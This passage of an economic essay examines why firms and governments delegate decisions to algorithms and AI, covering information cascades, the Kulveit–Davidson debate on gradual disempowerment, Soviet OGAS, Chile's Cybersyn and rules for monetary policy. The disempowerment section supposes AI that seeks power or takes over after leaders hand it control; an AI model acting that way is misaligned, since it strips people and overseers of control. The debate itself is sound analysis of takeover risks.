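A change in American rules provided a test of the visibility condition, though with human managers. From 2006, listed companies had to publish much more detail about how they paid their top executives. In *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, Bloomfield (2018) checked whether firms then began to pay their chief executives partly for revenue, as the quantity model predicts.

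In industries where one firm's expansion tends to make its rivals cut back, about 10% of firms adopted revenue-based pay for the first time in their first year under the rule. The figure was over 15% for firms with above-median market shares and below 7% for the rest. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries that behave more like the price model. After disclosure, firms whose rivals used more revenue-based pay had lower production costs, which suggests that they were producing less. A one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's production costs. There was no sign of this effect before disclosure.

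Firms could have copied one another's pay plans once these became public, but the increase began in the first year of the rule, when few plans had been published, and copying would not easily explain why large firms responded more. About 15% of firms in these industries already used revenue-based pay before the rule, so firms must have other reasons for using it. Bloomfield acknowledges that industries are notoriously difficult to sort by how they compete, and uses three separate measures.

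The published version, Bloomfield's *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (2021), reports that the change in pay coincided with higher production spending and lower margins, which fits the fall from £100 to £72 in the example. This is fairly good evidence that firms use delegation to influence their rivals when the rivals can see it. It is not yet known whether firms do so with algorithms, which most keep private.

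### Copying without evidence

Imitation can spread a technology that doesn't work, even among sensible people. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explained this as an information cascade, which begins when the choices people have seen others make outweigh their own evidence, so that their evidence stops affecting what they choose.

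In a simple hypothetical case, shops decide one after another whether to buy ordering software that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each shop runs a private trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each shop can also see which earlier shops bought the software, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the shop flips a coin.

The first shop follows its own trial. The second also follows its trial if the result agrees with the first shop's choice, and otherwise flips a coin. If both buy, the third shop buys too, even after a bad trial. The first purchase offsets the third shop's bad trial, and the second purchase is more likely to reflect a good trial than a coin flip. The fourth shop knows that the third would have bought whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from that purchase and is in the same position as the third. It therefore buys too,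 as does every later shop. If the first two shops both decline, every later shop declines for the same reason.

The chance that the first two shops both choose wrongly is 0.28, made up of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from two wrong trials and 0.12 from a wrong first trial followed by a coin flip that picks the wrong option. The chance that both choose correctly is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. In the other 24% of cases they choose differently, their evidence cancels out, and the process starts again with the third shop. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. If shops follow their own trial instead of flipping a coin, the share is 31%.

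A shop relying only on its own trial would be wrong 40% of the time, so a cascade of a thousand shops is barely more reliable than one shop. If 101 shops published their trial results instead, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The number of firms that have adopted an algorithm can therefore be very weak evidence that it works.

In this example, more accurate trials make wrong cascades less common. At 70% accuracy, about 25% of cascades are wrong. But Pastine and Pastine, in *Signal Accuracy and Informational Cascades*, show with simulations that more accurate signals don't always make a wrong cascade less likely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and Welch, reviews three decades of work on such models. In this literature, people form a herd whenever they end up acting alike, but a cascade also requires them to ignore their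 own evidence. If a hundred shops each get a good result from their own trial and buy because of it, they are a herd but not a cascade.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information. If a published trial that was 90% accurate found no benefit, the next shop would decline to buy even if its own trial had gone well. Shops that already had the software might keep it if removing it would cost more.

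Managers may also copy to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) assume that some managers are able and others are not, and that nobody knows which are which. Able managers tend to receive the same information because it reflects the truth, while the others receive noise. Suppose half of managers are able, all able managers see the same thing, and the rest effectively flip coins. If two managers act on what they see and agree, each is 60% likely to be able. If they disagree, each is 33% likely to be able. A manager who moves second therefore has reason to copy the first, even when her own information points to a different choice.

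A manager whose algorithm fails along with everyone else's shares the blame. If she leaves decisions to her staff and they fail while her rivals' algorithms succeed, she takes the blame alone. Where nobody has delegated yet, the same concern would discourage her from going first. Several of the largest trading firms refuse to let AI decide trades, which could reflect good judgement about the technology, but they could also be copying one another.

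DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They attribute this to pressure from governments and powerful partners, copying under uncertainty, and shared professional training. Only copying under uncertainty clearly involves adopting something because others have. A supplier that installs an ordering system because its biggest customer insists on it, for example, is avoiding a real loss.

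DiMaggio and Powell's theory may apply better to governments than models of market competition do. A finance ministry does not compete for customers, and it can rarely tell whether its forecasting formula is better than a neighbouring country's. Following other ministries, or the advice of economists who trained at the same universities, is at least easy to defend. Many firms face similar uncertainty, which DiMaggio and Powell expect to lead to copying. More than half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey found the value of AI hard to measure.

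### Telling the explanations apart

The theories make different observable predictions. A common cause is something that affects many firms at once, such as a fall in software prices or a new regulation.

| Observation | Competition | Imitation | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of firms that hold back | Worsen as direct rivals delegate | Don't depend on who else delegates | Don't depend on who else delegates |
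| Order of adoption | Spreads among firms with the same customers | Follows prominent firms, shared advisers and professional contacts, even across markets | Comes at about the same time everywhere, including at firms with no rivals or contacts |
| Growth in the delegated share | Delegators grow, and threatened rivals switch | Firms switch with no earlier loss of sales | Firms switch when the price drops below their own saving |
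| Response to a public trial that finds no benefit | Small, if rivals' delegation still hurts | Large in a cascade, smaller where managers fear standing out | Only firms with little to save give up |
| Profits once everyone delegates | May be lower than before | Fall by the cost of the software if it doesn't work | Rise by the amount saved |

No single row of the table is decisive. If firms compete on price, those that don't delegate may prosper, and a researcher who looked only for losses would wrongly conclude that their rivals' delegation had no effect on them.

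An experiment could better separate the effects of competition and copying. A supplier could give ordering software to a few randomly chosen shops in some towns and to none in others. If shops without the software did worse in towns where their rivals had it, the difference would measure the competitive penalty. To test for imitation, the supplier could tell some shops only how many others had bought the software, and others only how well it had worked. If knowing only the number of buyers made shops more likely to buy, they would be responding to other shops' choices without evidence of their own.

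### The gradual disempowerment forecast

Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms into a forecast for the whole economy. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because they depend on human labour. As AI replaces that labour, firms and governments would have less need to keep people satisfied, and people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to take power.

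They give four reasons why firms would hand over authority. One is competitive pressure, since they expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use. The other three would apply even without rivals: AI systems are easy to copy and can work without rest, they escape many of the taxes and rules that apply to employing people, and the expectation of automation discourages firms and workers from investing in human skills.

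This last reason, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, would make delegation hard to undo. If a bank stops training loan officers because it expects an algorithm to replace them, it may need the algorithm in ten years even if the algorithm is mediocre. The bank would then be unable to go back, even though it never had evidence that the algorithm outperformed loan officers.

In these theories, states would delegate to AI to compete with other countries, cut administrative costs and gain more control. A government that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind one that gives AI more power. AI officials might also appeal to rulers because they don't take bribes or build power bases. These changes could reinforce each other. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do now, and those companies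 could use their wealth to lobby for fewer limits on AI.

The argument from competition is plausible, but how fast delegation would spread depends on numbers that Kulveit and colleagues don't provide. Delegators would need to grow about 46 percentage points a year faster than other firms to go from 1% to half of a market in ten years through growth alone. Delegation could spread faster if firms switched for fear of falling behind, but the cause would then be that fear, whether or not it was justified, rather than faster growth. Selection is even weaker among states, because they rarely cease to exist.

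*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. It argues that a firm might want to keep some human discretion, but "cut-throat competitive pressures" from firms without that constraint may force it to stop. Slow human decisions would also hold back growth across the economy, and someone would be tempted to remove them to capture the missed gains. Growiec and Prettner expect the handover to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

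Their definition assumes a performance gap in every task, which is the claim that most needs evidence today. Their formal model calculates how much a planner acting for humanity should pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and finds that even a small risk justifies a lot of spending. It doesn't show that competition forces anyone to delegate. As for irreversibility, a widening performance gap would make it increasingly expensive for one firm to take decisions back, but a government could still require every firm to do so at once. That would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals, though not against foreign ones.

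### Would the people in charge let it happen?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that those in charge have strong reasons not to let competition take away their control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he notes that a few countries and a few companies lead the development of AI, and that perhaps dozens of people direct them. If engineers can make AI that does what its owners want, these people could ask honest and very capable AI advisers where the race was heading. Davidson doesn't see why they would keep competing until they had lost everything. He thinks it much more likely that a few people would gain extreme power while everyone else lost influence.

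Davidson also questions whether competition requires owners to give up what they own. An investor can let an AI system trade without any supervision and still keep the profits. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society could respond to a gradual problem as it developed.

Davidson compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable. In the quantity game, suppose two firms agree not to delegate and each earns £100 a year. A firm that breaks the agreement earns £112.50 a year until its rival responds, and £72 a year after that. If the rival responds after one year, cheating pays only if the firm values £1 of next year's profit at less than 31p today. A firm that values it at 90p would keep to the agreement even if the rival took 11 years to respond.

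Restraint looks fairly easy in this example as long as the rival survives to respond. If the first to delegate could drive the other out for good, the threat of a response would not deter it. Firms also face a legal difficulty. An agreement not to delegate keeps the price at £20 instead of £16, so a competition authority might treat it as a cartel.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. With about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, there would be many more people to coordinate. One country's AI might be unable to verify another's without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country would refuse to allow. In the delegation game, a firm that wants to frighten its rival has a strong incentive to reveal its aggressive algorithm, but a state secretly breaking an agreement would want to hide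 what it has delegated.

Kulveit replies that states and large companies don't really have dozens of people in control of them, and that the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say. This is Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, applied to a country.

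Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI with their own interests rather than those of the people who formally head them. If a government's AI serves the state in general, he argues, officials could end up merely approving its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. He therefore rejects Davidson's view that the danger depends mainly on badly aligned AI or on a few people gaining power.

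Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't protect its people, as states are formally supposed to do. Another participant challenged the example of the king. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne in a revolution, so English kings didn't lose their power through quiet administrative drift. This is a good objection to the example, because it suggests that people with formal power notice when they are losing it and fight back. It weakens the wider claim about institutions less, since modern ministers and chief executives can often do little against the organisations they lead.

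One of Kulveit's co-authors replied with an argument based more directly on competition. Safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that rivals won't use it, even when they know how to build it. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power in the short term to have any say later. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand power to badly aligned AI, but he doubts that this would be likely to disempower humans unless the AI itself sought power.

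## Computerised industrial planning from the 1960s to today

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether rivalry would lead states to hand over control. The Cold War offers a partial test, because Soviet and American officials each feared the other side's computers, and Soviet scientists had a detailed proposal for planning their whole economy by computer. Chile's socialist government tried a related approach on a smaller scale between 1971 and 1973.

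### A plan written as inequalities

The mathematics came from Leonid Kantorovich in Leningrad. In the late 1930s, engineers from the Plywood Trust asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines (Gardner, 1990, *L. V. Kantorovich*). Each machine was faster with some woods than others, and the trust wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions. Kantorovich's solution grew into linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and the limits can all be written as weighted sums of the quantities being chosen.

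Suppose a workshop makes tractors and pumps. A tractor takes one week of a crew's time and two tonnes of steel, and a pump takes one crew-week and one tonne. The workshop has 4 crew-weeks and 6 tonnes of steel, and the planners value a tractor at 3 points and a pump at 2. With x tractors and y pumps, neither below zero, the task is to maximise

3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 6.

The possible plans form a four-sided area on a graph, and in a problem like this, at least one corner is always a best plan. Making nothing scores 0, making four pumps scores 8, and making three tractors scores 9. Making two of each (x = y = 2) uses all the crew time and steel and scores 10, so it is the best plan.

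The method also puts a value on each resource. With a fifth crew-week, the best plan is one tractor and four pumps. With a seventh tonne of steel, it is three tractors and one pump. Both plans score 11, so an extra unit of either resource is worth 1 point, which economists call its shadow price. Shadow prices hold only within limits. Once the workshop has 6 crew-weeks, more labour is worth nothing because there is no steel left to work on.

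Shadow prices interested Kantorovich because they might let a central planner leave some decisions to factories. A proposed machine that needs two crew-weeks and one tonne of steel would use 3 points' worth of resources, so a manager who knows only the two prices can reject it if it is worth 2.5. But somebody still has to set the quantities, because prices alone don't determine them. A tractor uses 3 points' worth of resources and is worth 3, and a pump uses 2 and is worth 2, so a manager looking only at prices would have no reason to prefer two tractors and two pumps to three tractors.

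### Honest data and a chosen goal

False figures can lead to a worse plan even when the calculation is correct, and a better computer would not detect the problem. Suppose the workshop's manager claims that a tractor needs three tonnes of steel instead of two. The second limit becomes 3x + y ≤ 6, and the best plan becomes one tractor and three pumps, for 9 points. This plan actually uses 5 tonnes, so the economy loses a point and the manager keeps a spare tonne for emergencies.

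In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) said that the data required for planning often contained considerable errors and sometimes did not exist, because nobody had needed them before. He added that planners had to give people a personal interest in reporting truthfully, which was "not an easy job either".

Somebody also has to choose the objective, including how much each product is worth, because the algorithm can't determine it. Two tractors and two pumps remain the best plan as long as planners value a pump at between 1.5 and 3 points. At 1.4, the best plan is three tractors and no pumps. Kantorovich called the choice of objective complicated at the national level, partly because economists could describe production better than they could describe what consumers wanted.

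A correct solution to one factory's problem can cause trouble at others. A railway-car plant in Leningrad used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap, but local steel plants depended on that scrap. According to Gardner, Communist Party officials summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and the military, which needed him for its atomic programme, rescued him. A plan that covered all these plants could have accounted for the lost scrap, which is an argument for planning on a larger scale. But it would also have needed honest figures from many more managers.

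Gosplan, the state planning agency, repeatedly refused to apply Kantorovich's methods to the national economy. *In the service of plenty*, a history of his career, describes a 1954 letter to the Soviet premier that promised the methods would increase national output by 50–70%. According to the history, Gosplan's economists objected that shadow prices conflicted with Marxist theory by giving value to land and machines as well as labour, and that the calculations would need too much information and computing power. The economists accepted the methods for transport and for cutting materials, but only at local and industrial level.

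The first objection was ideological, but the second was reasonable. Halving the scrap in one plant is evidence of a performance gap on a narrow task, but it doesn't support a forecast of 50% for a country, where the data are worse and the goal is disputed. Twenty years later, Kantorovich himself said that many applications were still occasional and that nobody had found a generally acceptable way to use the methods in national planning.

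### OGAS

Viktor Glushkov, who led the institute of cybernetics in Kiev, wanted to go much further. Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. His project was the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials, OGAS. The fullest account of it is his own, which Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* reproduces. Glushkov dictated it from a hospital bed in January 1982, a few weeks before he died. He was bitter about his opponents, so his judgements of them call for some caution.

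Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy prime minister, told Glushkov to begin in November 1962. The first draft included nearly 100 computing centres in large industrial cities, joined by fast communication lines, and about 20,000 smaller ones in factories, ministries and regions. An official anywhere in the network could have called up any record in its data bank after an identity check. Glushkov also drew up mathematical models for managing the economy. He wanted to replace cash with electronic money, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to leave that out.

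CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* says that OGAS would still have run the economy by state plans instead of market prices, using computer models to make planning faster and smarter. *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, by the historian Vyacheslav Gerovitch, similarly describes the network that Soviet scientists proposed in 1961 as decision support on an enormous scale, with centres that would process economic data and suggest improvements. But a minister who received a consistent plan for 20,000 sites could hardly have changed one number without upsetting the others, so real authority might have passed to whoever built the models. Nobody can now tell from Glushkov's draft how much OGAS would have decided. A government commission removed the whole economic part, and by his account somebody burned it because it was secret.

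Glushkov estimated that the project would cost 20 billion roubles over 15 years and return at least 100 billion, but he cites no trial to support the estimated return. He told Kosygin that the project was more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. A group of economists offered Kosygin a rival reform, which they said would cost only the paper for the decree.

The agencies that OGAS would have affected also reviewed it. Vladimir Starovsky, who headed the Central Statistical Administration and had signed Gosplan's refusal of Kantorovich's proposal in 1944, argued that his office already supplied all the information the state needed. The government had his office rework the project for two years and then passed it to Gosplan, which proposed that the ministries build separate systems and join them later. That plan let each ministry keep control of its own data.

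The Politburo, the country's ruling committee, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970, when the party leader and Kosygin, by then prime minister, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, told the meeting about a poultry farm where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg, and said the country should automate its poultry farms first. The Politburo kept a network of computing centres but dropped the economic models and the powerful new committee that Glushkov wanted to run it. According to Benjamin Peters's 2016 history, quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*, the Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project.

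Glushkov later learned that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin that the party would use the new committee to monitor Kosygin's decisions. Factory managers had a similar reason to resist. In a declassified study of Soviet factory computing, the CIA (2012) expected managers to oppose integrated systems because such systems left "little room for error or obfuscation".

Besides facing opposition, Soviet planners had few computers. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) reports that Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Moscow institute that was supposed to design a national planning system got its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a high school because it had no building of its own. The institute's first network had two machines. When its economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the military's network, the ministry replied that it got all the money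 it asked for, and that if the two cooperated neither would get any. Even Glushkov hesitated at times. A catalogue note from RAND, an American research organisation, records that he called an overall network premature.

OGAS might therefore have failed even with full political support, for lack of computers or honestly reported data. The record shows only that the project never got far enough for these problems to stop it.

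### What each side feared

The Soviet Union at first opposed this kind of technology because of its rivalry with the United States. Peters (2012) describes in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* how a 1954 Soviet dictionary called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience, and how the campaign against it was mostly anti-American. Within ten years the party had adopted it as a science for building communism. The rivalry continued, so it can't explain both positions by itself. Stalin's death and the search for reforms that didn't involve terror explain more of the change.

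American officials took the new enthusiasm at face value. Baltic Worlds documents their alarm using papers in the Kennedy Library and CIA reports. The CIA set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and its head, John Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole industries with self-teaching computers. He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

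President Kennedy asked for an expert panel. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American corporations already did. Another, Herbert Simon, later called the CIA's report a fairy story. The science adviser Jerome Wiesner, who organised the panel, visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

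The United States did not build a planning system in response, but its defence research agency greatly increased funding for artificial intelligence from 1963, and several people involved had links to the panel. The timing suggests some influence, but the agency also had military reasons to want better computers.

In the Soviet Union, rivalry with the United States helped to revive OGAS. Glushkov recalled that Soviet leaders began to worry at the end of the 1960s, when they learned that the Americans were about to connect computers in different cities through ARPANET. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) includes a passage in which Peters also relates the Politburo meeting to ARPANET, which had gone online a year earlier. But ARPANET let research groups share computers and had nothing to do with managing an economy, so Soviet officials were comparing OGAS with an American counterpart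 that didn't exist, just as the CIA had imagined a Soviet one.

The fear of falling behind therefore spread even though no competitive penalty justified it. It led both governments to hold meetings and commission studies, but not to hand economic decisions to computers. Soviet opponents of OGAS could even use the American example to argue that American firms were merely imitating each other and the Soviet Union had no reason to join in. According to Glushkov, economists returning from the United States in the early 1970s reported that computers were a passing fad, and rumour had it that capitalists bought them only to avoid looking old-fashioned.

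### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became Chile's president in November 1970 and began to bring large parts of industry under state control. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. KoozArch's *How to manage a national economy* says that Flores wanted to raise production and gain more control over the growing state sector. Beer arrived in November 1971. According to Cabinet (2012), the resulting project, Cybersyn, had one mainframe computer and a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over telephone-like lines.

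Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes how the team built models of factories and a fast data link between them and the government. As designed, the system worked as follows:

1. Engineers drew a simple model of each factory and chose a few indicators, such as output, stocks of raw material and the share of workers absent.
2. The factory reported its figures by telex, normally every day, and staff in Santiago entered them into the computer.
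3. A program compared each figure with its own history and estimated whether a change was a passing blip or something lasting.
4. If the change looked important, the program flagged it to the factory's own manager, who had an agreed time to put it right.
5. If the problem outlasted that time, the alert went up to the next level, and eventually to the development agency's leaders.

The third step used Bayesian statistics, which update the odds of each explanation as data arrive. In a simplified example, absence at a cotton mill is normally about 5% and today it is 9%. On any given day, the chance of a one-day blip this size is 4%, the chance of a lasting rise is 1%, and ordinary variation almost never reaches 9%. After one bad day, a blip is four times as likely as a lasting rise. If tomorrow's figure is also 9%, two separate blips would be a rare coincidence (0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%), and the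 chance that the rise is lasting jumps from 20% to over 85%. A manager reading every figure from every mill might miss this, and one who reacted to every bad day would waste a lot of time.

Cybersyn's software made only a small share of the decisions. People chose the indicators, the size of change that mattered and the time allowed for repairs. Within those limits, the program selected the figures that deserved attention and, in the full design, decided when to move a problem up the hierarchy. It did not decide how to respond to absent workers or a cotton shortage. In the terms used for British finance, Cybersyn combined decision support with a little action within preset rules.

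Choosing what a superior sees is still a form of influence, as Aghion and Tirole's work on real authority implies. It also affects subordinates, since a factory could keep a problem to itself only for a limited time before the state found out. Beer meant this to protect local independence, but Figueroa (2023), in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics*, notes the project's ambivalent relationship with workers and its tension between technocracy and democracy.

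Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners and other businesses opposed to Allende went on strike and stopped much of Chile's transport. Officials used the telex network to learn where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were available, and then decided what to send where. The network helped because it carried messages quickly, while the statistical program played little part, so the episode is evidence for good communications rather than delegation. It is also unclear how much the telexes affected the outcome, since the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

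On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and the project ended with it. The system was never completely implemented, according to a summary of Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (MIT, 2011). Because the coup ended the project, its end is not evidence of whether managers would have kept Cybersyn or whether it could have raised production. Inflation, strikes and American efforts to damage the economy would have made its effect very hard to measure in any case.

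### What two unfinished projects can show

The failures of OGAS and Cybersyn are not enough to show that computerised planning fails in general. If half of all such projects succeeded, two chosen at random would still both fail a quarter of the time. These two are also famous partly because they were ambitious and ended dramatically, and historians would be less likely to study a routine project, such as a ministry adopting a formula for allocating coal. Neither system ran as its designers intended, so neither shows whether computerised planning performs better or worse than human planning.

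OGAS is, however, a good counterexample to the view that rivalry between states is enough to make them delegate. The Soviet leadership believed it was in a race and had a proposal, but the agencies that stood to lose authority blocked it for most of two decades. This supports Davidson's expectation that people in power will defend their control. It also fits Kulveit's view that leaders can't easily direct their own institutions, because Kosygin commissioned the project but could not, or would not, push it through. Neither point applies straightforwardly to modern governments, which can buy a working AI system for far less than 20 billion roubles and try it in one office.

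### Production targets and subsidies today

Electricity grids use something close to Kantorovich's idea. In much of the United States, grid operators run an optimisation program about every five minutes. It combines the power stations' offers with expected demand and the capacity of the lines, finds the cheapest way to meet that demand, and sends the stations new output targets. Wholesale prices come from the shadow prices in the same calculation. Operators can step in when something goes wrong, but most targets take effect without anyone approving them, which makes this delegation within preset rules.

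The grid avoids most of the difficulties that OGAS faced. It has one main product, its meters measure output almost instantly, and few people dispute its goal. Power station operators can still overstate their costs, so regulators monitor their offers.

Industrial subsidies are much harder to automate, and the degree of delegation is easy to misjudge. Suppose a ministry has £1 billion for new factories and receives 1,000 applications. An AI system scores all of them, officials read the 300 with the highest scores, and the minister signs 200 grants. The system's scores alone determined the refusal of the other 700 applications, because nobody read them. The ministry could still call this decision support, since a person approved every grant. A better test of delegation is what happens to the cases that no official reads. The same test applies to a state bank that uses AI to screen loans or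 a planning office that uses it to set production targets.

Today's technology would overcome some of the objections Gosplan raised in 1954. Computers can now easily handle a planning problem with thousands of constraints, and a language model can extract figures from invoices and reports that clerks once copied by hand. But the model can't ensure that firms report those figures honestly. Once firms learn that promising new jobs raises their score, they will promise more jobs, and the ministry will need inspectors to check. Somebody also has to decide how many jobs in a poor region are worth one new export factory. In the workshop, lowering the value of a pump from 2 points to 1.4 was enough to end pump production.

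## What governments have handed to formulas and AI systems

Monetary policy looks easier to automate than an industrial plan, because a central bank controls only a few numbers, chiefly an interest rate. Economists have proposed formulas for it for over 60 years, and the US Congress has debated whether to make the Federal Reserve use one. Most central banks still decide by committee. But in Sweden a formula has cut most retired people's pensions, and since 2025 several governments have announced that AI systems will help make their decisions.

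### Friedman's computer

The economist Milton Friedman wanted a computer to run American monetary policy. In one of his last interviews, which Mankiw (2007) quotes in *Mac or PC?*, he suggested that it should make the money supply grow by 3% to 5% a year, as measured by M2, which counts cash and the bank deposits people can easily spend. Friedman accepted that a wise and talented manager would, on rare occasions, do better than a fixed rate. But he was more concerned about disasters, and believed a computer would have done far better than the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, in the 1930s and both world wars.

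The proposal is based on the fact that total spending equals the quantity of money times its velocity, the number of times the average dollar changes hands in a year. Growth in money plus growth in velocity therefore roughly equals inflation plus growth in output. If money grows by 4%, velocity stays the same and output grows by 3%, prices rise by about 1%.

The weak point of a fixed money-growth rule is velocity, the ratio of total spending to the money supply. In the early 1980s, deregulation allowed American banks to pay interest on accounts that people used like cash, so people held more money for the same amount of spending. Friedman (1984), in *Monetary Policy Structures*, estimated that this reduced velocity by about 11%. If the whole fall had happened in one year, a computer that kept money growing at 4% would have let total spending drop by about 7% (1.04 × 0.89 = 0.93), enough for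 a severe recession.

Friedman allowed for the change by subtracting 8% from the money figures before he put them into his forecasting equations. His computer was supposed to make this kind of judgement unnecessary. Even with the adjustment, he forecast inflation of 6% to 8% by the end of 1984, but it stayed near 4%. According to *The Future of Monetarism after Milton Friedman* (Bordo, 2026), mistaken predictions like this one helped turn economists and central banks against Friedman's approach. The Fed had set targets for money growth since the 1970s, missed them badly once velocity became unstable, and went back to steering by interest rates.

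Bordo believes better measurement can restore the relationship between money and spending. He favours money figures that give more weight to cash and current accounts than to savings accounts, and he and a co-author used them to build a velocity model that fits the years from 1984 to 2023. Given the actual money figures for 2023 to mid-2025, the model predicted that total spending would grow by 6.3% a year, but it grew by 5.3%. A computer relying on the model would have overestimated spending growth by a percentage point. Bordo recommends using money figures only as a cross-check on interest-rate decisions. He notes that every such measure grew sharply in 2020 and 2021, before the inflation that central banks failed to foresee.

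### Why the Fed kept the decision

By 1984, Friedman thought Fed officials would never adopt his rule because it was against their interests. He had once assumed that they would adopt a good rule if economists could show them that it worked. If the Fed just added 3% to the money supply each year, he argued, people would soon notice that a computer could do the job. He told members of Congress that the Fed would then be "a modest accounting agency" and that nobody would rank its chairman as the second most important person in the country.

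Friedman's example was a 1975 resolution in which Congress told the Fed to announce its money targets a year ahead. He said that the Fed undermined it in two ways. It announced targets for several definitions of money, so that it could point to whichever one looked best. It also used what economists call base drift. Suppose the money supply is 100 and the target is 5% growth, but the supply grows to 108. Under a binding rule, the Fed would aim for 110.25 the next year, which is two years of 5% growth from 100. With base drift, it starts again from 108 and aims for 113.4, so it can meet each new target without correcting earlier misses.

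This is the same defence of authority that Soviet ministries mounted against OGAS, and it supports Davidson's view that people in charge don't give up control easily. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The rule's main assumption broke down within a decade, which would have given even public-spirited Fed officials good reason to drop the rule.

### The Taylor rule and the bills in Congress

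In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate itself:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y.

In this rule, i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its potential, the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. The first 2 is an estimate of the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second is the inflation target. With inflation of 4% and output 1% above potential, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. If inflation rises to 5%, it gives 9%. The interest rate rises one and a half times as much as inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after accounting for inflation. Bordo calls this the Taylor principle and describes it as a building block of the models central banks now use.

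The rule described the Fed's behaviour from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well. Taylor did not want officials to follow it mechanically, and one difficulty with doing so is that nobody can observe potential output. If officials think output is 1% above potential when it is really 3% below, the rule gives a rate 2 points too high. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that officials in the 1970s made the opposite error. They overestimated potential output, so a Taylor rule using the figures they had at the time would have given interest rates that were too low. The result also depends on the choice of inflation measure. In late 2015, American prices had risen by about 0.3% in a year, or 1.3% without food and energy. With output 2% below potential, the rule gives 0.45% on the first measure and 1.95% on the second.

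Even so, Republicans in Congress tried to write Taylor's rule into law. The House of Representatives passed one bill in November 2015 and included a similar provision in a larger banking bill in 2017, but the Senate passed neither. After each policy meeting, the Fed would have had to tell Congress which formula it was using and explain how and why it differed from Taylor's, which the bills spelled out term by term. Congress's auditors would have checked whether the Fed had complied. The Fed could have chosen its own formula and departed from it when conditions changed, as long as it gave reasons. The bills would have made it politically harder for the Fed to ignore a formula, but on a strict definition they would not have delegated the interest rate to one.

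In 2015, Fed Chair Janet Yellen told Congress that unemployment would have been substantially higher if the Fed had followed the bill's simple rule in the preceding years. She also objected that auditors' reviews would expose each decision to short-term political pressure.

The main argument for a rule is that officials with discretion are tempted to break their promises. Suppose a central bank promises 2% inflation, and workers agree to wages on that basis. The bank could then create 5% inflation, which would make labour cheaper and raise employment for a while. Workers who expect this will demand wages that assume 5%, and the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. A binding rule would make the promise believable. Most governments that accepted this argument made their central banks independent instead of giving them a formula.

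The argument against a rule is that its writer can't foresee every situation. If output is 6% below potential and inflation is 1%, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of −0.5%, and a central bank can't cut its rate far below zero before people switch to cash. The rule also assumes the normal rate after inflation is 2%. If that has fallen to 0.5%, the rate the rule gives will always be 1.5 points too high. Researchers have used AI to search for better rules, but so far mostly in simulated economies.

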